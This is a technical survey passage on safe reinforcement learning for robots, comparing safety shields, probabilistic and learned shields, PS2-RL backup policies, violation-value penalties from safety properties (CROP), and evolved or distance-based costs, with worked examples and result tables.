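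Either way, the robot has to keep the shield after training. Punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the trained policy avoids all of them, and sharing credit with them does not teach it to avoid any. A preemptive shield has a similar problem, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and so cannot learn from experience to avoid them.

### Training under a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving task, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. In the driving task, an agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In the grid worlds, shielded agents tended to learn faster, partly because the agent could rank three actions and the shield took the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the shield chose another action, and the agent learned about four actions in a single step.

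How the shield corrected unsafe actions affected the reward. In the grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for blocked ones found the shortest route. The others took a longer one.

The models in the grid worlds were exact. If the real environment does something that the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds, because the game counts every such case as a win for the agent. The shield also needs correct inputs. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the policy received only screen images, while the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to measure such quantities reliably.

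Size is another obstacle. The game combines every state of the automaton with every state of the model, and Marzari and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that the result can be exponentially larger than the original system. They add that shields have so far worked mainly in small problems with discrete states. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model can omit everything irrelevant to safety. Their driving shield took as input only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

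### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state, however small the chance. In a street where a pedestrian might step out at any moment, the shield could block almost every movement. Probabilistic shields accept some risk. An early paper on them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), uses probabilistic model checking to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state, given a model with known transition probabilities.

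Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the usual rule for probabilistic shields does not guarantee safety over a whole run. Under this rule, the shield computes the risk that remains if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible, and blocks the action if that risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest risk achievable from the same state.

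Suppose a robot has to cross ten junctions with a total collision risk of at most 10 per cent. At each junction it can cross slowly, with a 1 per cent risk, or quickly, with a 2 per cent risk. If it always crosses slowly, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. With a factor of 2, the shield allows a quick crossing every time, because no single choice more than doubles the remaining risk and the shield does not track the risk the robot has already taken. If the robot always crosses quickly, the total risk is 18.3 per cent.

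Keeping track would not remove the difficulty entirely. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and avoid interfering with any policy that meets it. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, and in each it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. The limit is a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so a policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the places is acceptable. But the shield's decisions depend only on where the agent is. If it allows the fatal action in the first place for one acceptable policy and in the second place for the other, it must also allow a policy that chooses the fatal action in both, which makes disaster certain. To guarantee the limit, it therefore has to interfere with at least one of the acceptable policies.

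The classical guarantee avoids this conflict because a single run can violate it and the shield observes that run, whereas a limit on probability applies across all possible runs. Heck and colleagues also build shields that do keep the total risk within the limit. These shields start out restrictive and allow more actions as they process recorded histories, but they can need a great many histories to become permissive.

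### Learning the shield from the agent's own runs

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that builds the model during training, so the designer has to specify only which events are unwanted. The algorithm stores the agent's runs as a tree and merges two points in the tree if the same long sequence of further moves had the same results from both. If an action leads to a crash from one point, the shield can then block that action at the other before the agent has tried it there. The algorithm regularly recomputes the model and solves the safety game again.

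A model built from a few runs has many gaps, and a classical shield would block every untried action. Waga and colleagues instead treat untried actions as safe until there is evidence that they are unsafe. The agent can therefore still have accidents, and the safety guarantee holds only in the limit, after enough exploration.

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each method on each task. The number of training episodes with unwanted events fell on all seven. In a car-racing task it fell by about 77 per cent, but in a grid world with a randomly moving second robot it fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600. The finished policies in that grid world were also worse, with mean reward falling from 0.37 to 0.07 and the share of safe test runs from 80 to 73 per cent. They suggest that the shield had generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. But in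 a taxi task, the reward improved and the share of safe test runs rose from 57 to 100 per cent. The method also lengthened training substantially, by up to two and a half hours.

The method assumes that the agent's and the environment's moves fully determine the result of each step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows the result to be random. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm counts transitions during training and can turn the counts into intervals that should contain the true probabilities. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it.

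The robust version is safer at first, but it can prevent the agent from learning an action's true risk. If it blocks an action, the agent collects no data on that action, so the interval stays wide and the shield may go on blocking it even if the true risk is 10 per cent. The optimistic version lets the agent take the risk and collect the data, so it learns partly from accidents, as training on soft costs does.

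### Calling the shield less often

A shield normally checks every step, even if the policy is already safe almost everywhere. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computing time this adds. They trained more than 250 policies with PPO on each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. With a shield, they also had no collisions. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

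The remedy is to find out in advance where the policy needs no supervision. A sampling algorithm first divides the input space into regions that seem safe and regions that do not. Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex solver, then checks every region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region moves to the unsafe group. This can leave around 60,000 small unsafe regions, and looking up the current input among so many would itself be slow, so a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, and shielding those takes extra time but does not weaken the guarantee. While the robot is running, the shield is active only inside the merged regions.

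In Particle World, the shield then ran on 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. Verification took about two hours per policy. On the second task, navigation without a map, the full shield made episodes take four to five times as long, and the selective shield reduced this to 1.5 to 3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification on that task to save time, so the safe regions there are based only on sampling. The method still needs a model of the environment to build the shield.

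### A backup policy instead of a solved game

Solving a game over all states is impractical for a drone with ten continuous state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids this with a method called PS2-RL. The method starts from a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe, such as a range of positions and speeds close to hovering. The first phase of training produces a backup policy that brings the robot into this region quickly without breaking a safety constraint. The training signal is β^N, with β between 0 and 1, if the robot arrives safely after N steps, and zero if it fails.

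The states from which the backup policy gets home within a fixed time play the role of the final set in the grid game. PS2-RL never lists them. At each step, it simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates which control inputs u would keep a safe return possible. If K(x) is the set of these inputs in state x, the robot executes

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u\in K(x)}\ \lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^{2},$$

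the allowed input closest to the one that the task policy π proposed. The backup policy needs no separate proof, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated return succeeds. In the second phase, the task policy trains with this correction in place. The correction is differentiable, so training can take into account how a change in the proposed input alters the executed one.

Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with soft methods and other safety filters on two simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of it. In the second, a drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. They trained each method ten times and tested every trained policy on 1,000 runs.

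Two of the soft methods train with soft actor-critic (SAC) and subtract a fixed penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each unsafe step. CPO and SAC with a multiplier both use a cost limit of zero. Model predictive shielding (MPS) allows an action if a learned recovery policy could still reach safety afterwards. The barrier-function filter lets the safety margin shrink only slowly when it is already small. The errors below are typical distances from the target path, measured sideways for the vehicle and in three dimensions for the drone.

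| Method | Vehicle error | Safe vehicle runs | Drone error | Safe drone runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, penalty 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier-function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
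| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The penalty of 1 was bound to fail on the vehicle task. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle that stops at the boundary is 0.7 metres off target. The reward function divides this error by 1.8, squares the result and multiplies it by 50, which gives a loss of about 7.6 per step. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made leaving the lane worse than stopping at the boundary, and safety came very close to that of the guaranteed methods. In the few drone runs that crossed the ceiling, the largest excess was four millimetres. But errors were about twice those of PS2-RL, and the method doesn't guarantee the same result on another task.

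The same experiment compares shielding with Lagrangian training. On the vehicle task, MPS was safe in 97.8 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, though MPS had a slightly larger error. On the drone task, their errors were nearly equal, and only MPS was always safe.

The conditions favoured the shields. Both target paths leave the safe area by design, so the reward encourages violations throughout. A limit of zero is also the hardest case for a multiplier, because the multiplier can then never fall. MPS and PS2-RL both had an exact model of the robot's motion for their checks, whereas the multiplier method uses no such model. MPS also trained its policies with a different algorithm, so the shield does not account for the whole difference.

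How much a shield reduces reward depends on how well the robot can recover. When Yun and colleagues replaced the learned backup policy with a hand-designed one, the drone stayed safe, but its error rose from 0.59 to 1.34 metres. The hand-designed policy could recover from only 60 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 84 per cent for the learned one, so the drone had to keep further from the ceiling.

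The last test removed the correction from the best drone policy after training. The drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, peaking about half a metre above it on average. The correction had blocked every crossing during training, so the network never needed to learn to stay below the ceiling.

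## The case for safety properties collected during training

Marchesini, Marzari and their co-workers start from rules about forbidden actions, as designers of shields do, but use the rules to train the policy. After training, the policy alone controls the robot.

### What one collision leaves out

Suppose the robot drives forward with an obstacle four centimetres ahead and hits it. An indicator cost marks only that combination of state and action as unsafe. It gives no information about driving forward with the obstacle three centimetres ahead, or with the goal slightly further to the left, although both would probably end in a collision too. Under the Lagrangian method, the cost critic needs further collisions to learn that these cases are unsafe. Marchesini and colleagues object to indicator costs mainly for this reason. They add that the networks that estimate future cost are often inaccurate,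 so even many collisions may not produce a good critic.

This objection is right about the signal, but it overstates the problem for learning. The cost critic is a neural network, so when training raises its estimate for one state, its estimates for similar states usually rise too. The critic therefore gains some of the missing information without further accidents. But nobody controls how far the increase spreads, and it can also raise estimates for states where the action is harmless.

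The designer, however, often knows the robot's size and top speed, and can use them to work out how close an obstacle must be for driving forward to cause a collision. Marchesini and colleagues propose specifying the set of states in which an obstacle is that close and checking what the policy would do across that set.

### A property as a list of intervals

Marzari and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, give an example for a robot with five laser readings, x₀ to x₄. The readings lie between 0 and 1, a small value means a near obstacle, and x₂ points straight ahead. Two more inputs, x₅ and x₆, give the distance and heading of the goal. The network has one output for driving forward and one for each turn. The property is

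$$x_0,x_4\in[0.95,1],\quad x_1,x_3\in[0.03,0.08],\quad x_2\in[0,0.05],\quad x_5,x_6\in[-1,1]\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{not forward}.$$

Under this property, the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle fills the view ahead and both sides are open, wherever the goal is. The 0.05 is the distance the robot needs at full speed to turn away from an obstacle in front of it.

A state belongs to the region only if all seven inputs lie in their intervals, so the region is a seven-dimensional box. Each of the five laser intervals is 0.05 wide. The box therefore covers 0.05⁵ of all combinations of laser readings, or about one part in three million.

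A designer can also write a much wider rule. Marchesini and colleagues, whose robot has eleven laser readings, wrote one that restricts only the front reading and so covers 5 per cent of all combinations of readings. This rule applies to far more accidents, but it also includes states in which the robot has obstacles on both sides and turning would be as dangerous as driving on.

If the robot has continuous controls, the property has to forbid a range of actions. In a test with a simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues forbade actions that matched the harmful one up to decimal precision.

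### The violation value

A trained network rarely obeys a broad rule for every input in its region. A verifier that answers only yes or no would therefore fail almost every policy, and give no indication of which is worst. In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a graded measure, which they called the violation rate. Later papers call it the violation value. It is the share of the property's region in which the policy chooses the forbidden action. For a region X and a forbidden action k,

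$$v=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in X:\ \pi(x)=k\}}{\mathrm{vol}(X)},$$

where vol is the volume and π(x) the action that the policy chooses for input x.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work this out by hand. Let x be the front reading and h the heading of the goal, from −1 to 1, with 0 straight ahead. The forward output is 1 − |h|, which favors driving forward when the goal is in front of the robot. The turning output is 0.75 − 5x, which grows as the obstacle gets closer. The property forbids driving forward when x is between 0 and 0.05, whatever the heading.

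The network breaks the rule wherever 1 − |h| > 0.75 − 5x, or equivalently |h| < 0.25 + 5x. This covers a quarter of all headings at x = 0 and half at x = 0.05. The share grows linearly in between, so the violation value is the average, 37.5 per cent.

The violation value depends on the bounds the designer chooses for the box. In the five-reading example, the 2023 paper lets the distance to the goal range from −1 to 1. A distance cannot be negative, so the robot can never receive half of the inputs in the box. Marzari's doctoral thesis of February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, limits the distance to between 0 and 1. This correction can change the violation value for the same network.

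Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli also built ProVe, a verifier that computes the value with interval arithmetic. For a box of inputs, ProVe calculates the lowest and highest value that each output could have and compares the ranges. In the small network, if the heading is between 0.6 and 1, the forward output lies between 0 and 0.4 and the turning output between 0.5 and 0.75. The ranges do not overlap, so the network never drives forward in that part of the region. If the heading is between 0 and 0.2, the forward output is at least 0.8, and the network always drives forward. Between 0.2 and 0.6 the ranges overlap, so the comparison does not show whether the network drives forward. ProVe then cuts the box into smaller ones and repeats the comparison until it has a result for every box or reaches a minimum size.

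The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of rounds of cutting. A better program is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because Marzari shows that computing the exact value is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

### Sampling instead of proof

Training needs a new violation value after every unsafe event, because the policy keeps changing. Marchesini and colleagues therefore estimate it by passing random points from the property's region through the network and counting how often it chooses the forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues credit the technique both to this work and to an earlier paper by Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022).

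Five points from the region of the small network might give these results:

| Front reading | Goal heading | Forward output | Turning output | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | forward |
| 0.04 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | forward |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | turn |
| 0.03 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | turn |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | turn |

Two of the five points break the rule, so the estimate is 40 per cent; the exact value is 37.5 per cent. The points are invented sensor readings, so the robot doesn't have to visit any of these states.

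Marchesini and colleagues tested the estimate on ten networks from random moments in training and three hand-written properties, which forbid driving forward, turning left or turning right towards a close obstacle. ProVe gave an average violation value of 76.53 per cent and took 157 seconds. With 10,000 random points, the estimate was 76.17 per cent and took 0.06 seconds. With 100 points, it was 76.00 per cent but hardly any faster to compute, because the computer passes a whole batch of points through the network at once.

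The gap of 0.36 percentage points is probably not all sampling error, since ten networks with 10,000 points for each property should produce a random error of about 0.1 points in the average. ProVe stops splitting regions at a minimum size, so part of the difference may come from its own figure. An error this small makes little difference to a training signal. However, these networks were easy to measure because they broke the rules in about three quarters of each region. Rare violations are much harder to find by sampling.

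### From a share to a penalty

The method subtracts the violation value from the reward, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-v_t\big)\Big],$$

where v_t is the violation value at step t, or zero if no property applies. If several properties cover the same state, the method averages over them. With 80 per cent for one property and 20 per cent for another, the penalty is 0.5.

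Suppose a robot collides after driving forward, as its policy does in 90 per cent of the region. In a second collision, the policy drives forward in only 2 per cent of the region and would normally have turned, but the robot drove forward because training makes it try random actions. A fixed penalty would subtract 1 in both cases, while the violation value subtracts 0.9 for the first collision and 0.02 for the second. The agent therefore loses much more reward when a collision reflects its policy than when it results from random exploration.

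The penalty also shrinks as the policy improves, and Marchesini and colleagues compare its role to that of a Lagrange multiplier. But a multiplier responds to a cost limit, and this penalty has none, so the designer cannot specify how many collisions are acceptable. The policy's safety depends on the size of the penalty relative to the rewards, so Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties also applies here.

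Marchesini and colleagues defend penalties by arguing that a constraint rules out some policies and can hinder exploration, while a penalty leaves every policy available and may not change the best one. They concede that in navigation the penalty is meant to change the best policy, so that the robot goes round obstacles.

They also point out that the method needs no cost critic. This removes one network from training, but PPO's network for estimating future reward now has to learn to predict the penalties too.

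The penalties can be as rare as the costs they replace. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, summarise the method as computing a violation value after each collision. Used this way, the signal carries more information than an indicator cost but arrives no more often. A hand-written property could produce penalties more often, because in the procedure Marchesini and colleagues published, the robot incurs a penalty whenever it is in a property's region, which can happen before it touches anything.

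### Where hand-written properties run out

Someone has to write the safety properties, and Marzari and colleagues report that earlier projects used only three to five. Simple rules such as "do not turn right if there is an obstacle close to the right" are easy to think of. It is much harder to list every dangerous combination of sensor readings among moving obstacles, or to say which joint movements will make a four-legged robot fall.

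During training, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of their hand-written properties covered each unsafe state, and the average was below one. Some accidents therefore happened where no property applied, and the method had no region in which to compute a violation value. To ensure that every accident had at least one property, they created an extra one after each unsafe event, with a box of fixed size around the state and the action that the robot had taken.

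They kept the hand-written properties because one accident reveals only one bad action. If the robot is in a corner, driving forward and turning left may both be dangerous, but a collision while driving forward produces a rule only against driving forward.

### How CROP builds and merges properties

Marzari and colleagues then removed the need for hand-written rules with CROP (collection and refinement of online properties), where "online" means during training.

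When an action leads to an unsafe event, CROP takes the state just before the event and turns each input x into an interval from x − ε to x, for a small ε. It then forbids that action in the box these intervals form. With ε at 0.05, a front reading of 0.06 becomes the interval from 0.01 to 0.06. According to Marzari, the intervals extend only downwards to leave out situations that could not occur. This also makes physical sense for a laser reading, because a lower value means a nearer obstacle, but for the heading of the goal the direction is arbitrary.

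A robot that keeps hitting obstacles would soon produce a great many small boxes, several of them for much the same situation. CROP therefore compares each new property with earlier ones that forbid the same action. It keeps two properties separate if, for at least one input i,

$$(X_i\subseteq\psi\ \text{ or }\ X'_i\subseteq\psi)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{gap}(X_i,X'_i)>\beta.$$

X_i and X′_i are the two intervals for that input, and ψ is the range of readings that counts as dangerously close. The gap is the distance between the nearest ends of the intervals, or zero if they overlap. The experiments used β = 0.1, and in the illustrations ψ runs from 0 to 0.09.

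A robot might collide once with an obstacle straight ahead and once with an obstacle at the edge of its view. For the outermost laser, the interval might be 0.95 to 1 in the first collision and 0.04 to 0.09 in the second. The second interval lies in the dangerous range and the gap between the intervals is 0.86, so CROP keeps the two properties separate. If neither interval lies in the dangerous range, CROP ignores a difference of any size, because a distant wall should not affect whether two head-on collisions are similar.

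The designer has to supply the dangerous range, which is specific to the task. CROP therefore requires some knowledge of the task, but much less than a full set of rules does.

If no input separates the two properties, CROP merges them. For each input, it takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. Suppose the robot drives into an obstacle twice. Just before the first collision its laser readings are 0.80, 0.90, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.70, and just before the second they are 0.90, 0.75, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.30. With ε at 0.05, and leaving out the position of the goal, the properties are:

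| Laser | First collision | Second collision | Merged property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| x₁ | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| x₂ | 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.06 |
| x₃ | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.07 |
| x₄ | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.70 |

Only x₂ and x₃ have intervals in the dangerous range, and for both, the intervals from the two collisions overlap, so the gap is zero. The gap of 0.35 for x₄ is ignored because neither reading indicates a close obstacle. The last column shows the merged property that Marzari and colleagues use as an illustration. Its box has about 90 times the combined volume of the two original boxes, and CROP treats driving forward as wrong everywhere in it.

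CROP then draws 10,000 points from the box and subtracts the resulting violation value from the reward. Merging makes that value more informative, because in a very small box the policy usually makes the same choice everywhere and the value is close to 0 or 1. A larger box is more likely to include both states where the policy drives forward and states where it turns.

### How the first property enters the store

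CROP never collects any properties if its algorithm is implemented exactly as printed. The store of properties is empty at the start of each episode. After an unsafe event, the algorithm loops over the stored properties that contain the previous state and forbid the same action, and it adds the new property only inside that loop. Because the store is empty, the loop never runs. Marzari's thesis prints the loop in the same form.

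The loop also has a problem when a stored box contains the previous state. The new box contains that state too, so the two boxes overlap on every input. All the gaps are then zero, and the similarity rule can never keep two properties apart.

The program that Marzari and colleagues ran must have worked differently, since they report that it collected many properties. A later method, ε-retrain, suggests how. It starts some training runs in regions around past failures so that the agent can practise there. Its store of regions is also empty at first. After a failure, the method looks for a similar region in the store and adds the new one if it finds none. If CROP does the same, it compares a new property with all stored properties for the same action, merges it with a similar one if there is one, and otherwise stores it separately. This would also explain why the boxes for x₄ in the illustration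 above are far apart.

CROP empties its store of collected properties at the start of every episode, because the store would otherwise keep growing. Only their effect on the network lasts, so an engineer has no list of properties to read when training ends. When Marzari and colleagues formally verified the finished policies, they went back to five hand-written properties.

Emptying the store also means merging matters only if a run continues after a collision, as it did in the CROP experiments. If a collision ends the run, each episode has at most one unsafe event, so the store never holds two properties to merge.

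### The guarantee added in 2025

The journal version, *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, September 2025), gives the sampled violation value a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari sets out the derivation in his thesis.

Let p be the true violation value and p̂ the share of violations among m points, drawn independently and uniformly from the region. The number of violations among the points is then like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that such a number is far from its expected value, which here is mp. An error of τ in the share is an error of τ/p relative to that expected value, and the bound gives

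$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\tau\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-m\tau^2/(3p)}\ \le\ 2e^{-m\tau^2/3}.$$

The last step removes the unknown p, which is at most 1. To keep the probability of a larger error below η, it is enough to draw

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{3}{\tau^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\eta}$$

points. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, τ is 0.05 and η is 0.01, which gives 6,358 points. With the 10,000 points that CROP uses, the guaranteed error at the same confidence is about 4 percentage points.

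The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of sensor readings, so a larger network makes each point slower to evaluate but doesn't increase the number of points needed.

The bound is also looser than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result on averages of independent samples, replaces the right-hand side with 2e^(−2mτ²). It gives the same guarantee with only 1,060 points, and with 10,000 points the error is at most 1.6 percentage points. It also applies directly when the violation value is smaller than τ, while the form of the Chernoff bound in the thesis assumes a relative error below 1.

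This guarantee applies only to the measurement and does not establish how safe the policy is. It is more than sufficient for a penalty, since losing 0.40 has nearly the same effect on the agent as losing 0.37, but it is weak for certifying a finished policy. If the policy chooses the forbidden action in one ten-thousandth of the region, a sample of 10,000 points has a 37 per cent chance of containing no violation. Marzari acknowledges that the number of points needed can grow exponentially if violations are rare enough, and recommends formal verification before deploying the policy on a robot.

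He also examines a theoretical problem with the penalty. In a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on what happens at the current step, but a violation value depends on the whole policy. The same collision might therefore bring a penalty of 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later. To address this, he adds a "fingerprint" to the sensor readings, consisting of the policy's current action probabilities and the training step. It omits the stored properties, which also affect the penalty. The longer input slowed learning in his tests, so his main experiments use a version of CROP without the fingerprint.

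The method is so far limited to short lists of numbers, such as laser readings. A small change in those readings is roughly what the robot would sense from a slightly different position. But a small change in every pixel of a camera image only adds noise to the same view, so a box around the image does not contain the views from nearby positions. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a learned model of its environment to work out the unsafe region.

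## The case for keeping costs and making them more informative

Several groups accept Marchesini and colleagues' objection to indicator costs but would rather change the cost than abandon it. A constrained Markov decision process allows any number as a cost, so a designer can replace the 0 or 1 with a more informative signal and keep the cost limit, the multiplier and the rest of the training method.

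### Two algorithms with a cost limit of zero

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) began by training agents in Safety Gym using either CPO or PPO with a multiplier. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost per run fell to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both algorithms still produced unsafe events after training had converged.

He et al. first tried negative cost limits. CPO came close to zero cost at a limit of −0.1 and reached it at −1, but with a heavy loss of reward. Because costs are never negative here, no policy can meet such a limit, so every CPO update goes toward reducing cost. PPO with a multiplier did no better with negative limits than with a limit of zero.

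They next tried a cost for moving closer to a hazard. If δ_t is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t, the cost is

$$c_t=\max(\delta_{t-1}-\delta_t,\ 0).$$

A robot that moves from 2 metres to 1.5 metres from a hazard incurs a cost of 0.5, and moving away incurs no cost. PPO with a multiplier ended with almost no unsafe events and a satisfactory reward. CPO quickly reached zero unsafe events but lost a lot of reward, probably because this cost penalises an approach from any distance, so nearly every route to a goal in a cluttered arena exceeds a cost limit of zero.

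Two variants did worse. The first removed the maximum, so moving away from a hazard produced a negative cost that cancelled the cost of moving closer. The costs of a run then added up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot could drive through a hazard and out the other side at no net cost. Neither algorithm reached zero unsafe events with this variant. The second gave a cost of 1 to every step that brought the robot closer. CPO then reached zero unsafe events and PPO came near it, but both lost most of their usefulness at the task.

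### Evolving an extra cost

AutoCost automates the search for a better cost. It keeps the original cost and adds a second one, computed by a neural network with only 41 parameters. The network takes eight distance readings for hazards, has four hidden units, and produces one nonnegative output.

The search starts with 50 random networks. For each network, the program trains one agent with CPO and another with PPO and a multiplier, using the sum of the two costs and a limit of zero. It keeps the five networks with the lowest original cost after training. If more than five reach zero, it keeps the five of those with the highest reward. It then creates the next generation by adding random noise to the parameters of these five networks or multiplying the parameters by random factors.

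He and colleagues ran the search on one task, in which the Point robot drives to goals among circular forbidden zones. No network in the first generation eliminated unsafe events, but more and more did in later generations. They tested the one with the highest reward on other tasks without further search, using five training runs for each task.

With the Point and Car robots, both algorithms reached zero unsafe events on all four combinations of task and obstacle. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO with a multiplier gave a meaningful result, because CPO learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. The extra cost reduced the reward of both algorithms on the Point tasks. The paper plots these results as learning curves. Its tables cover settings and computing time, which was 54 hours for the search and about four hours for training on each task.

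The sum of the two costs stayed above its limit of zero, even after unsafe events had stopped. The agents were therefore violating their training constraint throughout, and the extra cost in a band around each hazard kept them out. A hand-tuned safety margin also eliminated unsafe events, but the agents earned much less reward. Training with only the extra cost left some unsafe events, though far fewer than training with only the original cost.

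He and colleagues blame the original failure on indicator costs, which are either 0 or 1. According to their appendix, however, only the pillars used such a cost. The cost in the forbidden zones was max(0, R − δ), where R is the radius of the zone and δ the robot's distance from its centre, so it already measured how far the robot had intruded. Measuring the depth of an intrusion was evidently not enough, and the improvement came from a signal that starts outside the zone.

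The result is also dated. CPO and PPO with a multiplier were already old baselines in 2023, and the team didn't test PID control of the multiplier. Newer methods such as ALaM, which uses a separate multiplier for each state, might depend less on an informative cost.

### What a distance-based cost assumes

To penalize a robot for approaching a hazard, the designer must know where every hazard is at every step. Adding a safety margin also requires knowing each hazard's size. A simulator provides this information, but a real robot has to estimate it. The designer must also assume that distance is a good measure of danger, though a robot driving parallel to a wall ten centimetres away may be safer than one heading straight for it from fifty centimetres away.

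The evolved cost needs only sensor readings, but someone first had to decide which objects were dangerous. Each distance sensor in Safety Gym detects only one kind of object, and He and colleagues gave the network only the sensor for hazards, although they describe the search as requiring no expert knowledge. CROP needs a comparable input, the range of readings that counts as dangerously close.

The search also causes many more accidents, because each generation trains 100 agents from scratch and many of them collide throughout training. This is acceptable in simulation but rules out running the search on a physical robot.

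### A penalty graded by distance

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduces Reintrainer, a training system that combines hand-written safety properties with graded penalties. Reintrainer alternates between training the policy and formally verifying it until the verifier has proved every property. When the policy breaks a property during training, the penalty is small if the state is near the edge of the property's region and largest if it is around the middle.

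One task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The safety property forbids a large torque when the pendulum is nearly upright and moving slowly. One input, the sideways position of the tip, has an interval from −0.1 to 0.1. In the simplest version of the measure, a position of 0.05 is halfway between the edge and the middle of this interval, so it contributes a distance of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues compared several penalties on this task. They repeated training 20 times with each penalty and tested every policy on 100 runs. Rewards are negative, so a reward closer to zero is better.

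| Penalty | Average reward | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −146.5 | 7.4 |
| Constant, −2 per violation | −153.7 | 6.9 |
| Sum of raw distances | −152.9 | 10.6 |
| Normalised distance | −148.6 | 10.4 |
| Distance weighted by each input's influence | −151.9 | 9.7 |
| Full method | −144.8 | 9.6 |

The full method also weakens the penalty as the verifier finds the policy closer to obeying the property. The normalised distance beat the constant penalty by about 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the difference could be chance. The full method's 1.7-point lead over no penalty could easily be chance.

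The comparison also measures reward, not safety. In the main experiments, a pendulum policy trained without any penalty already passed verification. The ablation therefore gives modest evidence that a graded penalty interferes less with the task, but no evidence that it makes the policy safer.

### A car that is too fast to brake

Distance alone does not account for momentum. Suppose a car must not cross a line 30 metres ahead. It is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so it will cross the line whatever the policy does. Yet an indicator cost stays at 0 until the car crosses.

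A cost critic can warn earlier, but it estimates the cost under the current policy, so it can't separate violations that are unavoidable from those the current policy merely fails to avoid. With ten steps per second, the first car crosses the line after 20 steps even with full braking. At a discount factor of 0.99, its expected cost is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A second car is travelling at the same speed but is 44 metres from the line, and its policy has not yet learned to brake. It crosses after 22 steps, at a discounted cost of 0.80. The two costs are almost equal, although the second car could still stop four metres before the line.

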